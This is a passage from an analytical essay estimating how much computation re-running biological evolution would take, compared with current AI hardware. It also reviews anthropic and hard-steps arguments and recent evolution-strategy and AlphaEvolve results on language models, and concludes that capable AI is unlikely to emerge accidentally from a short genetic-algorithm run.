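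Most of the neurons belong to insects. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each had the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. This is a generous estimate, since most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons each. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied it by ten to cover all other animals, giving a total of 10^25. Humans hardly affect this total, because before farming there were fewer than ten million people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

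The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP for each simulated second. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million. Dividing the neuron into many compartments multiplies that by 1,000 to 10,000. Treating groups of neurons as single units can reduce the computation for the simple model by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The full range is about 1 to 10^10 FLOP per neuron per second.

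To fit a billion years into a one-year run, the simulation has to go a billion times faster than life:

neurons × FLOP per neuron per second × speed-up = 10^25 × 10^10 × 10^9 = 10^44 FLOP per second

That is the upper end of the published range. The lower end is 10^31, but multiplying the inputs gives 10^34 even with the lowest figure for simulating a neuron, 1 FLOP per second.

A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the published range corresponds to a total of 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP, and the corrected lower end to 3 × 10^41 FLOP. The one-year deadline affects only how fast the computer must be, so a ten-year run would need the same total.

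### Worms, and a count of creatures

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who was forecasting when AI would transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, used evolution as one of six "biological anchors" for the computation needed. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the derivation. Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 10^16 seconds. The typical ancestor was tiny, so Cotra took the nematode worm as the average animal, with 10^21 of them alive at a time and each performing about 10^4 FLOP per second. The total is

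10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 FLOP

This is close to the corrected lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, mainly because both calculations assume that simulating a neuron takes little computation. Cotra allowed about 30 FLOP per second for each of a nematode's roughly 300 neurons. Simulating the same worms with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons would take about 4 × 10^45 FLOP. Estimates for larger brains are no more certain. One method discussed by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second for a human brain.

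Cotra meant the anchor as a soft upper limit, assuming that human engineers' methods are at least about as efficient as natural selection, and gave it a weight of only 10% in the forecast.

The figure also implies that evolution searched by running a very large number of small tests. If a worm lives for a month, simulating its whole nervous system for that month takes about 3 × 10^10 FLOP, or three seconds on one processor core. On this estimate, evolution ran about 4 × 10^30 such tests. A 10,000-core cluster running one-second tests would complete about 4 × 10^9 in five days.

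A direct count of creatures gives similar numbers. Shulman and Bostrom cite Eric Baum, who very roughly estimated in 2004 that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. The lower figure can't include microbes, because more than 10^30 of those are alive today. Baum used the count to show that evolution could not have found working genomes by brute force. Even 10^40 blind trials are only enough to find a specific sequence of about 133 bits, while the functional part of the human genome holds around half a billion bits. Nearly all of that information must have come from selection building on earlier successes.

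### How far short a short run falls

The chips that train AI systems are far faster than the processor cores in the earlier examples. Nvidia's B300 now brings in most of the company's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). It performs a little over 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second at the low precision that neural networks use. One B300 does more arithmetic in a day than the 10,000-core cluster does in five days.

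Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers don't publish most of their figures, so larger runs have probably taken place. According to Epoch, the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, older Nvidia chips that each perform about 10^15 FLOP per second. Which site is largest depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle first, with 1,037 megawatts in November, while Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks Colossus 2 in Tennessee first by computing capacity. A site with twice New Carlisle's computing power would narrow the gaps below by only about a third of an order of magnitude.

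The last three columns show how many orders of magnitude each run falls short of the published lower end, Cotra's figure and the upper end.

| Run | Total FLOP | Short of 3 × 10^38 | Short of 10^41 | Short of 3 × 10^51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-core laptop, 12 hours | 3 × 10^15 | 23 | 25 | 36 |
| One B300 chip, one day | 2 × 10^20 | 18 | 21 | 31 |
| Largest known training run | 5 × 10^26 | 12 | 14 | 25 |
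| New Carlisle, one month | 2 × 10^27 | 11 | 14 | 24 |
| 15 million H100s, one month | 4 × 10^28 | 10 | 12 | 23 |

(The last row is The Decoder's figure for the whole world's AI chips in January 2026. Apart from the training run, the totals assume that the hardware works at full speed throughout, which it rarely does.)

In 2012 the fastest supercomputer performed 10^16 FLOP per second, and Shulman and Bostrom concluded that even a century of continued progress at the usual rate would not be enough. Progress has since been faster, partly because companies now link hundreds of thousands of chips and use less precise arithmetic. Epoch AI reports that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, a month at the largest site would reach 10^41 FLOP in about 27 years. It's hard to see how that growth could continue for so long, because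 at New Carlisle's present efficiency, 10^41 FLOP would take about 40,000 times the energy that the Earth absorbs from the Sun in a year.

### What a computer could skip

These totals assume that a computer would have to repeat everything evolution did, including a great deal that contributed nothing to intelligence.

Natural selection also acted on fur, digestion and immunity, and much of it went into continuing contests between hosts and parasites. Lethal mutations kept recurring after selection had removed them. Even where intelligence helped, a larger brain used more energy and took longer to mature, and an animal likely to die young gained little from being able to learn. Populations also got stuck at local optima that an engineer might notice and avoid, for example by setting a series of intelligence tests that become harder in small steps.

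Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding this waste could cut the computation needed by many orders of magnitude, but they found no way to tell whether it would be 5, 10 or 25. Reducing Cotra's figure by 5 orders of magnitude leaves 10^36 FLOP, still almost nine orders of magnitude more than New Carlisle can do in a month. Reducing it by 10 leaves a gap of nearly four orders of magnitude, and reducing it by 25 leaves 10^16 FLOP, which a laptop could do in a day and a half.

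So the savings are at least as uncertain as the total. They also apply in full only to a project meant to evolve intelligence. A run meant to schedule lorries gets some of them automatically, since its programs have no bodies to grow and no parasites to resist. It doesn't get the graded intelligence tests, because its operators have no reason to write any. It also doesn't get ready-made neurons, which both estimates assume, unless somebody supplies them.

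### What evolution had for free

Sempere, by contrast, objects that the estimates are too low because they cover the animals' neurons but not their environment. To rerun evolution, a computer would also have to simulate what the animals saw, ate and fled from. Sempere doesn't know how detailed that simulation would have to be, and suggests a range from the video game Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, to a whole planet.

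In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt estimated how much computation Sempere's examples would add. Running the hardware for one Minecraft game for a billion years would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and running an existing simulation of the atmosphere for as long would take about 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible beside the 10^41 FLOP for the neurons. But one game could hardly hold 10^21 worms, and if every worm had its own game, the games would take 50 million times as much computation as the neurons. The computation needed for the environment therefore depends on how many creatures can share one and how simple it can be. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, one reader thought it plausible that very long training on quite simple games would be enough.

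Other critics replaced Cotra's calculation with their own. One blogger proposed simulating every atom, using 1 FLOP per second for each, and arrived at 10^60 FLOP, which Ahuja and Schmidt consider too low for such a simulation. Ege Erdil started from the energy the Earth takes in, about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Erasing one bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy, so this energy could support only a limited amount of computing. Erdil made rough deductions for the inefficiency of real physical systems and for energy that played no part in evolution, and arrived at 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

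Ahuja and Schmidt kept Erdil's method but assumed that living things compute about as efficiently as a human brain or body. This lowers the limit to 6 × 10^40 or 2 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure. The limit applies only to the computing that life itself can have done. Simulating life could require more, because, as they point out, simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself.

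Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a faithful copy of nature would be the best place to evolve intelligence. An artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning might work better and take far less computation. They also considered letting simulated brains control real robots. This would remove the need to simulate the environment, but evolution would then run at the speed of the physical world, and its important stages could take millions of years.

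In an ordinary short run of a genetic algorithm, the environment is only what the fitness function includes. Simulating a week of lorry deliveries, for example, takes almost no computation, but there is far less to learn from them than from a forest or a sea.

### Would evolution usually succeed?

All the estimates so far assume that a planet like the Earth usually produces intelligence with this much computation. The Earth's history alone can't confirm that. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, compares intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on Earth, yet bats and dolphins have it. But every intelligent species will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, even if that happened on only one planet in 10^1000. This is an observation selection effect, in which the way the evidence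 reaches us guarantees what we see. The physicist Brandon Carter drew attention to it in a paper on evolution, Carter (1983), which argued that scientists must allow for their own limitations as organisms as well as those of their instruments.

*Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, a post by Erdil, describes evolution as a search that runs on many planets and succeeds on only a few. If intelligence needs extraordinary luck, the Earth's 10^41 FLOP is the computation used by just one successful search. An artificial search that was sure to succeed might also need as much computation as the failed ones used.

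Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and Shulman and Bostrom compare two rules. Suppose ten people will exist if a fair coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You wake up in a room but can't yet see its number.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If you then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads becomes a hundred times as likely as tails, because everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only one person in a hundred would be after tails. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours possibilities with more observers. Tails therefore starts out a hundred times as likely as heads, and learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms makes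 the two equally likely.

Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence alone is not evidence that intelligence evolves easily. If the group we treat ourselves as sampled from consists of evolved intelligent beings, all of them find that they evolved, whether intelligence is common or rare. Evidence about how easily it evolves has to come from details that our existence didn't guarantee.

The self-indication assumption leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. A universe where intelligence evolves easily has vastly more observers like us, so the assumption raises its odds by a factor of 10^1000 relative to a universe where intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10^1000. Almost no biological evidence could outweigh that. Intelligence probably doesn't evolve very easily, though, because it would then usually appear early in a planet's life, and ours appeared late. Still, anyone who accepts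 this assumption can treat the computation evolution used on Earth as roughly typical, to within some orders of magnitude.

However, the same reasoning settles other questions too easily. Anyone who gives even a tiny chance to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. Shulman and Bostrom leave the choice between the assumptions open. The biological evidence matters mainly to people who reject the self-indication assumption, since that assumption makes the evidence nearly irrelevant.

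### Crows and octopuses

Our existence guarantees that intelligence evolved along the line that led to us, but not that it evolved in other animals, such as octopuses. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a small wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, memory and the use of tools. Similar abilities evolved in crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Without any training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

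It would be a strange coincidence if each of these lineages had needed extreme luck. So the step from a simple nervous system to an animal that learns and uses tools is probably not extremely hard, at least given the Earth's conditions and that common ancestor.

The qualification matters because the evolution of the ancestor itself may have been the unlikely step. All these animals inherited neurons from it, and perhaps some less obvious feature that makes nervous systems easy to enlarge. Eyes similarly evolved many times, but always with light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. An unlikely step may also have come later, between the abilities of a crow and those of a person, because no other surviving species has made that step. Shulman leaves three possibilities open: human intelligence is fairly easy to evolve, it is a hard step from animals like these, or the ancestral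 nervous system was unusually easy to build on.

### Hard steps

The timing of events on Earth is another kind of evidence. Carter noticed that the time intelligence took to appear is within a factor of about two of the Sun's total lifetime. Biology has little to do with how stars burn, so there was no reason to expect the two times to match. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) uses radioactive substances to illustrate how unusual such a match is. Of about 3,000 half-lives, only 38 are within a factor of ten of one year.

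Carter's explanation was that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star can keep a planet habitable. On the few planets where intelligence does appear, it must do so before the habitable period ends, and it would tend to appear late in that period. If so, evolution must have passed through one or more "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the whole habitable period.

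If there are n such steps, the chance of completing them all within a time t is proportional to t^n, so the timing of intelligence on Earth limits how large n is likely to be. The Earth will probably remain habitable for about another 1.1 billion years, which means intelligence appeared about 80% of the way through its habitable period. With seven hard steps, only 0.8^7, or 21%, of the planets that produce intelligence would do so this early. With more steps, the share would be even smaller. Carter first proposed one or two steps. He returned to the question in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), using shorter estimates of the Earth's future.

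We can't tell from the timing how hard each step was. Suppose burglars have one hour to open five locks in order, and we hear only from those who succeed. For them, a lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a million years will each have taken about a quarter of an hour, because anyone slower ran out of time.

The computation needed depends mostly on when in evolutionary history the hard steps occurred. The intervals between them should average hundreds of millions of years, so Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one is likely in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If the hard steps were the origin of life and the first complex cells, a programmer with a working computer does not need to reproduce them. Erdil estimates that allowing for luck could add up to six orders of magnitude to Cotra's figure, but would add nothing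 if the abilities that matter for general intelligence arose within the last ten million years.

The correction is limited because a longer search improves the odds quickly. Erdil used a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which about one planet in 10^20 produces a civilisation that spreads through space, after about six hard steps. Simulating 10^20 planets would add 20 orders of magnitude to the computation needed. But with six hard steps, the chance of success grows with the sixth power of time, so running one planet about 2,200 times as long raises it by the same factor. With three hard steps, the run would have to be nearly five million times as long.

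Several recent papers question whether there were any hard steps. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; journal version 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues argue that humans may have appeared late because the Earth wasn't suitable for them earlier. People need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level to live permanently, and the air didn't reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago, after 91% of the planet's history.

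Biologists often treat an evolutionary step as improbable because it seems to have happened only once, but Mills and colleagues offer other explanations. Earlier examples may have died out without leaving fossils, or the first species to make the step may have occupied all the available niches and kept out later ones. For example, plants and algae descend from a cell that swallowed a photosynthetic bacterium over a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this event was unique, until they found that an amoeba had done much the same thing around 100 million years ago. Only three species of amoeba with this adaptation are known, and if they had died out early enough, nobody would have known about them. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, only to offer a testable alternative.

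This fits the biologist's earlier point that how long a trait took to evolve is a poor guide to how hard it was. It hardly changes the computing estimate, though. Cotra's count covers only the last 600 million years, so removing the wait for oxygen cuts the estimate by about a third.

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue instead that evolution had two especially hard transitions, to the genetic code and to symbolic language. In each, a code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code. For instance, the machinery that reads DNA is itself built from instructions in DNA. The code and its interpreter must become established together, which small separate improvements can't easily achieve, so there is a wide gap in the fitness landscape. A computer already has an interpreter for its programs, so a genetic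 algorithm need not make the first transition. Language would be a more serious obstacle, because it is recent and closely tied to general intelligence. But the proposal is a conjecture supported by a mathematical model, and no one has measured how wide either gap was.

Researchers still dispute the selection effect. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarises Whitmire's case, made in 2023 and 2025, that the existence of life on Earth is evidence that life starts easily. Carter assigns our existence a probability of 1 whether or not life starts easily, because we already know that we exist. Whitmire replies that a fair test must use the probability of our existence before anyone knew the outcome. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) sides with Carter and treats life's early start on Earth as something that may be a selection effect and can't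 be used to infer how readily life starts. Both arguments concern the origin of life, but the same disagreement applies to intelligence.

### What premise 4 can support

The premise is true of evolution as it happened. Even the lowest published estimate of the total computation is ten orders of magnitude more than 15 million H100s could do in a month. To produce intelligence on a laptop overnight, a run would have to be about 10^25 times as efficient as evolution was by Cotra's estimate. An accidental run would have to reach that efficiency without anyone trying for it, which is a good reason to think an accident improbable.

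Cotra's estimate of the computation evolution used doesn't set a minimum for capable AI. Developers trained today's capable systems with about 10^27 FLOP, about 14 orders of magnitude less. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* argues that a theory that accounts so badly for deep learning deserves no further attention. This is a strong objection to using the estimate to forecast AI in general, but a weaker one to using it for genetic algorithms. Today's systems were trained by gradient descent, which calculates a useful direction for every weight at once, and they learned from text written by people whose intelligence evolution had already produced. A genetic algorithm that starts from random code has neither advantage.

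The figure is also not a firm maximum. A project with 10^41 FLOP could still fail if intelligence evolved on Earth through unusual luck, if the simulated world was too simple, or if real neurons do more than is captured by models that need little compute.

These totals don't apply to a genetic algorithm that starts from copies of a trained network. That network is already the product of a large training run, so the computation still needed depends on how far it is from general ability, which we can't infer from the history of life.

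## The case that evolutionary methods are underrated

Programs evolved from scratch have a weak record, either because evolution is a poor method or because people have used it poorly. Some researchers have long favored the second explanation, and since 2025 they have been able to cite much better results. Evolutionary methods can now improve neural networks with billions of weights, which requires searching far larger spaces than the ones where these methods previously failed.

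### Learning to evolve

In the mailing-list exchange of May 2001, Sandberg said that evolutionary algorithms were great for specialised modules but lousy at ill-defined problems and at problems so complex that the search space becomes too difficult. Leitl (2001), in *Keeping AI at bay*, replied that nobody had yet built a real evolutionary algorithm. He said that populations were too small, and that runs were too short because hardware was slow and each fitness test took so long. Worse, in his view, experimenters fixed the mutation rule in advance. The result, he wrote, was a "weakly biased random search".

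Leitl argued that in biology, mutation and the material it acts on have adapted to each other. Genomes can drift along large neutral networks, from which a small step can lead to many different designs. Genomes have also become modular, so a mutation can move a limb to another part of the body without turning it into a random mass of tissue. Nothing comparable happens when a genetic algorithm replaces one instruction of a program with another. Leitl concluded that "we must first learn to evolve".

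Leitl admitted this was pure speculation. Sandberg had tried evolving mutation rules and found it very hard, probably because a good rule depends on the problem. He thought no good rule exists for arbitrary, complex and ill-defined problems.

Leitl was as enthusiastic about evolution as anyone on the list. In September 2000, in *Why would AI want to be friendly?*, Leitl called evolutionary algorithms by far the simplest way to produce robust, open-ended intelligence, but said brute force alone would not be enough. With the wrong initial settings, Leitl argued, one could run random code forever on computers the size of a solar system and get nothing, and finding the right settings might take several decades of hard work. In the next message in *Keeping AI at bay* (2001), Leitl proposed breeding a chess player by evolving neural networks that play one another over many rounds, but added that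 neither the hardware nor the know-how existed. If the method takes decades to learn, a short run is unlikely to produce capable AI by accident.

### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Clune (2019) turned a similar hope into a research programme in *AI-GAs*. Clune observed that most researchers invent one component of intelligence at a time and assume that somebody will eventually fit them together. Clune proposed building an AI-generating algorithm, which would learn both the components and how to combine them. It needs one part to search for network architectures, another to improve the learning algorithm itself, and a third to generate the environments in which the learners train.

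Clune thought this path was more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first, though he was highly uncertain. He had two main reasons. First, learned systems have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones. In computer vision, for example, researchers spent decades writing detectors for edges and textures, but from about 2012 networks that learned their own detectors did better. Second, evolution has already produced general intelligence once, so an algorithm of this kind can work.

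The proposal gives little support to the idea that capable AI could emerge by accident. Clune calls the computation that natural evolution used "unfathomable" and considers it an open problem how to manage with less. The hardest part is generating the environments, because a fixed environment limits what a learner can become. Practising Go, for example, will never produce a program that writes poetry or drives a car. A genetic algorithm that schedules lorries also has one fixed environment, and nobody is trying to enrich it. Clune doubts that rewarding intelligence directly would help either. He borrows an example from Stanley and Lehman, in which a breeder who gave IQ tests to bacteria would not learn which ones to keep.

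### How much design can a search do?

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes (2021) expected people to design the crucial learning algorithm themselves and use automated search only for a few settings, such as the number of layers or the learning rate. Byrnes argued that automated search works best for programs that run quickly and are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises objects in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on a few simple principles and can take weeks to run.

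Slow tests limit how much information a search can contribute. Suppose a project tests 16 learning algorithms for a month, keeps the best, and repeats the cycle. Choosing one of 16 supplies at most four bits, so a year yields at most 48 bits. Byrnes likewise expected such a search to supply only dozens of bits, enough to adjust a human design but probably not to create a new one.

Byrnes also expected an evolved learner to run slowly. If a search can only arrange matrix multiplications, and the learner needs to sort a list, the search has to build a sorting routine out of them. That routine could be many times slower than ordinary code.

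One commenter objected that Byrnes had ignored the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's argument that simple, general methods that take advantage of growing computing power do best in the long run. The commenter also cited Clune, AutoML-Zero and a 2021 search by Co-Reyes and colleagues, which had found a standard method of learning from rewards. Byrnes answered that Sutton's examples of success were all learning algorithms written by people. The 2021 search had filled in one formula, containing at most 104 bits, inside what would be thousands of lines of human code. Its designers had also made sure that the known method was among the possible answers.

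That is a fair account of the search, though 104 bits is still far more than blind search could find. Another commenter made the stronger objection that automated search had, in a sense, already produced a learning algorithm, because GPT-3, a 2020 language model, could read an article and then answer questions about it. Byrnes partly agreed but doubted that such a model could become generally intelligent without further training while in use.

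Capable AI did come from human-designed training methods, as Byrnes expected. But much of its ability to learn from a text or a few examples arose inside the network, as gradient descent searched for weights that nobody could have set by hand. Gradient descent gets far more information from each test than a genetic algorithm does, so Byrnes's point about slow tests still applies to evolution, especially to a short run.

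### Billions of weights, thirty copies

An evolution strategy is an evolutionary method that works on a list of numbers, such as the weights of a network. It makes copies of one parent, adds different random noise to each, scores them, and moves the parent towards the copies that scored well. Until recently, researchers had used it on networks of up to a few million weights, usually with thousands of copies per step.

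Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied it to all the weights of language models up to a thousand times larger, with only 30 copies per step. The main task was Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The team compared the results with those of reinforcement learning, the usual way to tune a language model by rewarding good answers. They scored the same number of answers for every method, and tuned the settings separately for each model only in the reinforcement-learning runs.

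| Model | Before tuning | Best reinforcement learning | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

A year later, members of the same team studied how 30 copies could be enough. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) tuned the 7-billion-weight Qwen model on Countdown and on small Sudoku puzzles for 500 steps, scoring every copy on 800 problems. Early on, some copies did better than the parent. Later, nearly all the copies did worse than the parent at every step, yet the parent kept improving.

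The explanation lies in how the method combines the copies:

step = (α / N) × Σ Zᵢεᵢ

Here εᵢ is the noise in copy i, Zᵢ is how many standard deviations that copy's score was above or below the average, N is the number of copies, and α sets the step size. Even when every copy scores worse than the parent, the differences between their scores show which directions are promising.

A simplified model, in which the score rises steadily in one direction, shows how an average of bad copies can be an improvement. The averaged step moves a distance α in that direction on average. It also moves sideways by about α√(d/N), where d is the number of weights in the network and N is the number of copies. With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, it moves about 15,000 times as far sideways as uphill. Moving sideways does no harm on an even slope, but on a curved one it lowers the score by an amount that grows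 with the square of the distance. The noise in each copy had a scale of σ = 0.001, and α was 0.0005, so the averaged step is only about an eleventh as long as the distance from the parent to a copy. Its sideways movement therefore lowers the score by only about 1/120 as much as a copy's does, while it moves about half as far uphill as a typical good copy.

A genetic algorithm that used the same amount of noise and accepted only copies better than the parent would have stalled at that stage. Moving a short distance towards the best of the 30 copies and ignoring the rest also worked, but not as well as averaging. Less noise produced more copies that beat the parent, but much slower progress. The success of evolution strategies is therefore only partly a success for genetic algorithms, which work by keeping the best candidates.

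Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) proved in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that if the noise shrinks fast enough as the number of weights grows, the average step of an evolution strategy approaches the step gradient descent would take. The size of the search space is then no more of an obstacle to the evolution strategy than it is to gradient descent.

Sarkar and colleagues also made training about a hundred times faster for billion-weight models with large populations. Ordinary noise needs a separate random number for every weight, about 16.8 million for a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. They instead draw one random number for each row and each column, 8,192 in all, and multiply a weight's row and column numbers to get its noise. In twelve hours on 32 processors, they raised a 14-billion-weight model's score from 7% to 33% on problems from a 2025 American mathematics competition.

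Runs like these are short. The Countdown run took 500 steps, tested 15,000 copies and required 12 million answers. A blind search with 15,000 tries would find programs with a rarity of about 14 bits. If an answer averages 500 words, a 7-billion-weight model needs about 8 × 10^19 FLOP to generate them all, or half a day on a single B300 chip at full speed.

### What lies near a trained network

Some improvements to a trained model need only one round of random changes and selection. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made up to 5,000 versions of a trained language model by adding random noise to its weights, kept the 50 that did best on a small set of problems, and had them vote on answers to new problems. On 200 chips, a search with 2,000 versions took 3.2 minutes and brought a 7-billion-weight model to 70% on Countdown. Across several tasks, the method mostly matched or beat reinforcement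 learning that used the same amount of training computation.

Gan and Isola measured the density of improvements directly, as the fraction of noisy versions of a model that beat the original by a given margin. This fraction rose steadily with model size, and on some tasks more than half of all random changes helped. When they applied the same procedure to untrained networks, accuracy stayed near zero at every size. The procedure also failed on GPT-2, a small early language model.

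A much smaller experiment by Gan and Isola showed how training affects whether random changes are useful. They trained networks to continue simple curves, then checked whether random changes helped them to continue a straight line. Random changes had almost no effect on an untrained network. When a network had been trained on many kinds of curve, random changes produced versions that continued the line in many different ways, including correctly. A network trained only on straight lines was already nearly perfect, so random changes didn't improve it.

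There may also be only a few useful directions. Gan and Isola cite a 2026 result by Morris and colleagues, who taught models to do mathematical reasoning tasks by changing only 13 parameters. If a task depends on so few directions, the billions of others hardly affect the search.

It is less clear how much these searches improve a model's abilities. On a set of school mathematics problems, versions of a 3-billion-weight model scored 86.7% by voting on answers. About 19 percentage points of that came from questions the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and about 12 from questions it had got wrong.

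In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) obtained similar gains without changing the weights. A language model gives every possible next word a score and usually picks one with a high score. Dufour and colleagues made many versions of a model by adding a fixed random amount to each word's score, then combined the answers of the best 50 by vote. On a standard set of mathematics problems, this raised one model's accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, while random changes to the weights reached 74.7% with the same number of versions. On Countdown, asking the original model many times and taking the most common answer raised accuracy from 66.6% to 92.1%, slightly better than either kind of random change.

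Dufour and colleagues don't rule out that many better networks exist near the trained one. But if voting alone can produce the same gain, the gain isn't evidence that the search found a more capable network.

Research on ordinary training supports the same conclusion. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) adapted 18 language models to 17 tasks by adding one list of numbers to the signals in each layer, the same for every question. Average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, as much as with a standard method that has far more adjustable parameters. Since the addition never varied, the original network must have distinguished the questions by itself. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the models already had the expertise and the addition only brought it out. The main exceptions were tasks built on arbitrary rules, such as a made-up table of words,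 which the models could learn only from the new examples.

### A language model evolved from random weights

Sarkar and colleagues also used an evolution strategy to train a small language model from random weights, without gradients. The network had six layers and predicted text one character at a time. It used only 8-bit integers, which are awkward for gradient descent.

The evolved model needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of new text when evolution used over a million noisy copies per step. Treating all byte values as equally likely would need 8 bits. A different type of network, with the same number and width of layers, reached 3.58 bits when trained with a simple form of gradient descent on the same amount of text per step. Evolution did far worse with only two copies per step.

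This is the best evidence here that evolution can produce a learned system without help from gradient descent. In a smaller example, Dailey and colleagues used an evolution strategy to train a network of 60,000 weights from random values to recognise handwritten digits. In both cases people had designed the network and chosen a task that gives partial credit for almost any improvement. A language model's score improves slightly whenever the model makes the right character slightly more likely, so there are few of the gaps between one improvement and the next that stop an evolving program.

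The evolved language model, however, took about 180 times as many processor-hours as the one trained by gradient descent, although a single processor was enough. Nobody has shown how that ratio changes with model size. If it stayed the same, using evolution to repeat the largest known training run would take about 9 × 10^28 FLOP, more than twice what 15 million H100s could do in a month. It would also need the same enormous collection of text. Nobody would do this by accident, although a company might one day choose to.

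### Letting a language model write the mutations

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, evolves programs instead of weights, and a language model writes the mutations. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the system gives the model some of the better programs in the population and prompts it for improved versions. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) explains that the user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a function that scores the results.

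The rest of the system is a fairly conventional genetic algorithm. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how the system discards incorrect programs and keeps good programs of different lengths and complexities to maintain variety. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source successor, divides the population among separate islands and performs crossover by prompting the model to combine ideas from several programs. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites several more successors, including ShinkaEvolve and EvoX.

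These systems have produced new mathematics. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used one to look for grids of zeros and ones that have as many ones as possible without a forbidden pattern. There are astronomically many possible grids, but the system searches through programs that construct them, and the language model proposes mostly sensible programs.

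Suppose an improvement requires ten new lines of code, or 300 characters. If only one exact text would work, random bytes would produce it with probability 2^-2400, a rarity of 2,400 bits. If a language model writes a suitable version once in a thousand attempts, the rarity is about ten bits. The space of possible programs is the same size in both cases, but training on human code has made the model more likely to write useful ones.

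In effect, this supplies what Leitl said was missing in 2001. The mutation rule now reflects how programs work, so it can move a whole function or replace one method with another without breaking everything else. Using a language model also meets part of Sandberg's objection, since one model can propose changes for many problems. But the model learned this rule through gradient descent on text and code that people had written, not through evolution.

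The evolutionary part may not add much. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports that simpler methods can compete with it. The capable AI in such a system is the language model, which is there from the start and doesn't improve during the search, because AlphaEvolve doesn't change its weights. If the haulage company ran such a system for a week, it would get a better scheduling program, but no capable AI would have emerged.

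### Where the rare program came from

Nearly all these successes began with something that gradient descent had already found.

| Search | What it started from | What it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Trained language models | All the weights |
| Gan and Isola | Trained language models | All the weights, in one round of guesses |
| Sarkar and colleagues, mathematics | Trained language models | All the weights |
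| AlphaEvolve and successors | A simple program, plus a trained language model to edit it | The program |
| Sarkar and colleagues, text prediction | Random weights | All the weights of a small network |

Many settings of a network's 7 billion weights would work equally well, but no blind search would come near any of them. Gradient descent had to find one first. The evolutionary run then needed only the few more bits of information that separate a model that is poor at Countdown from one that is good at it.

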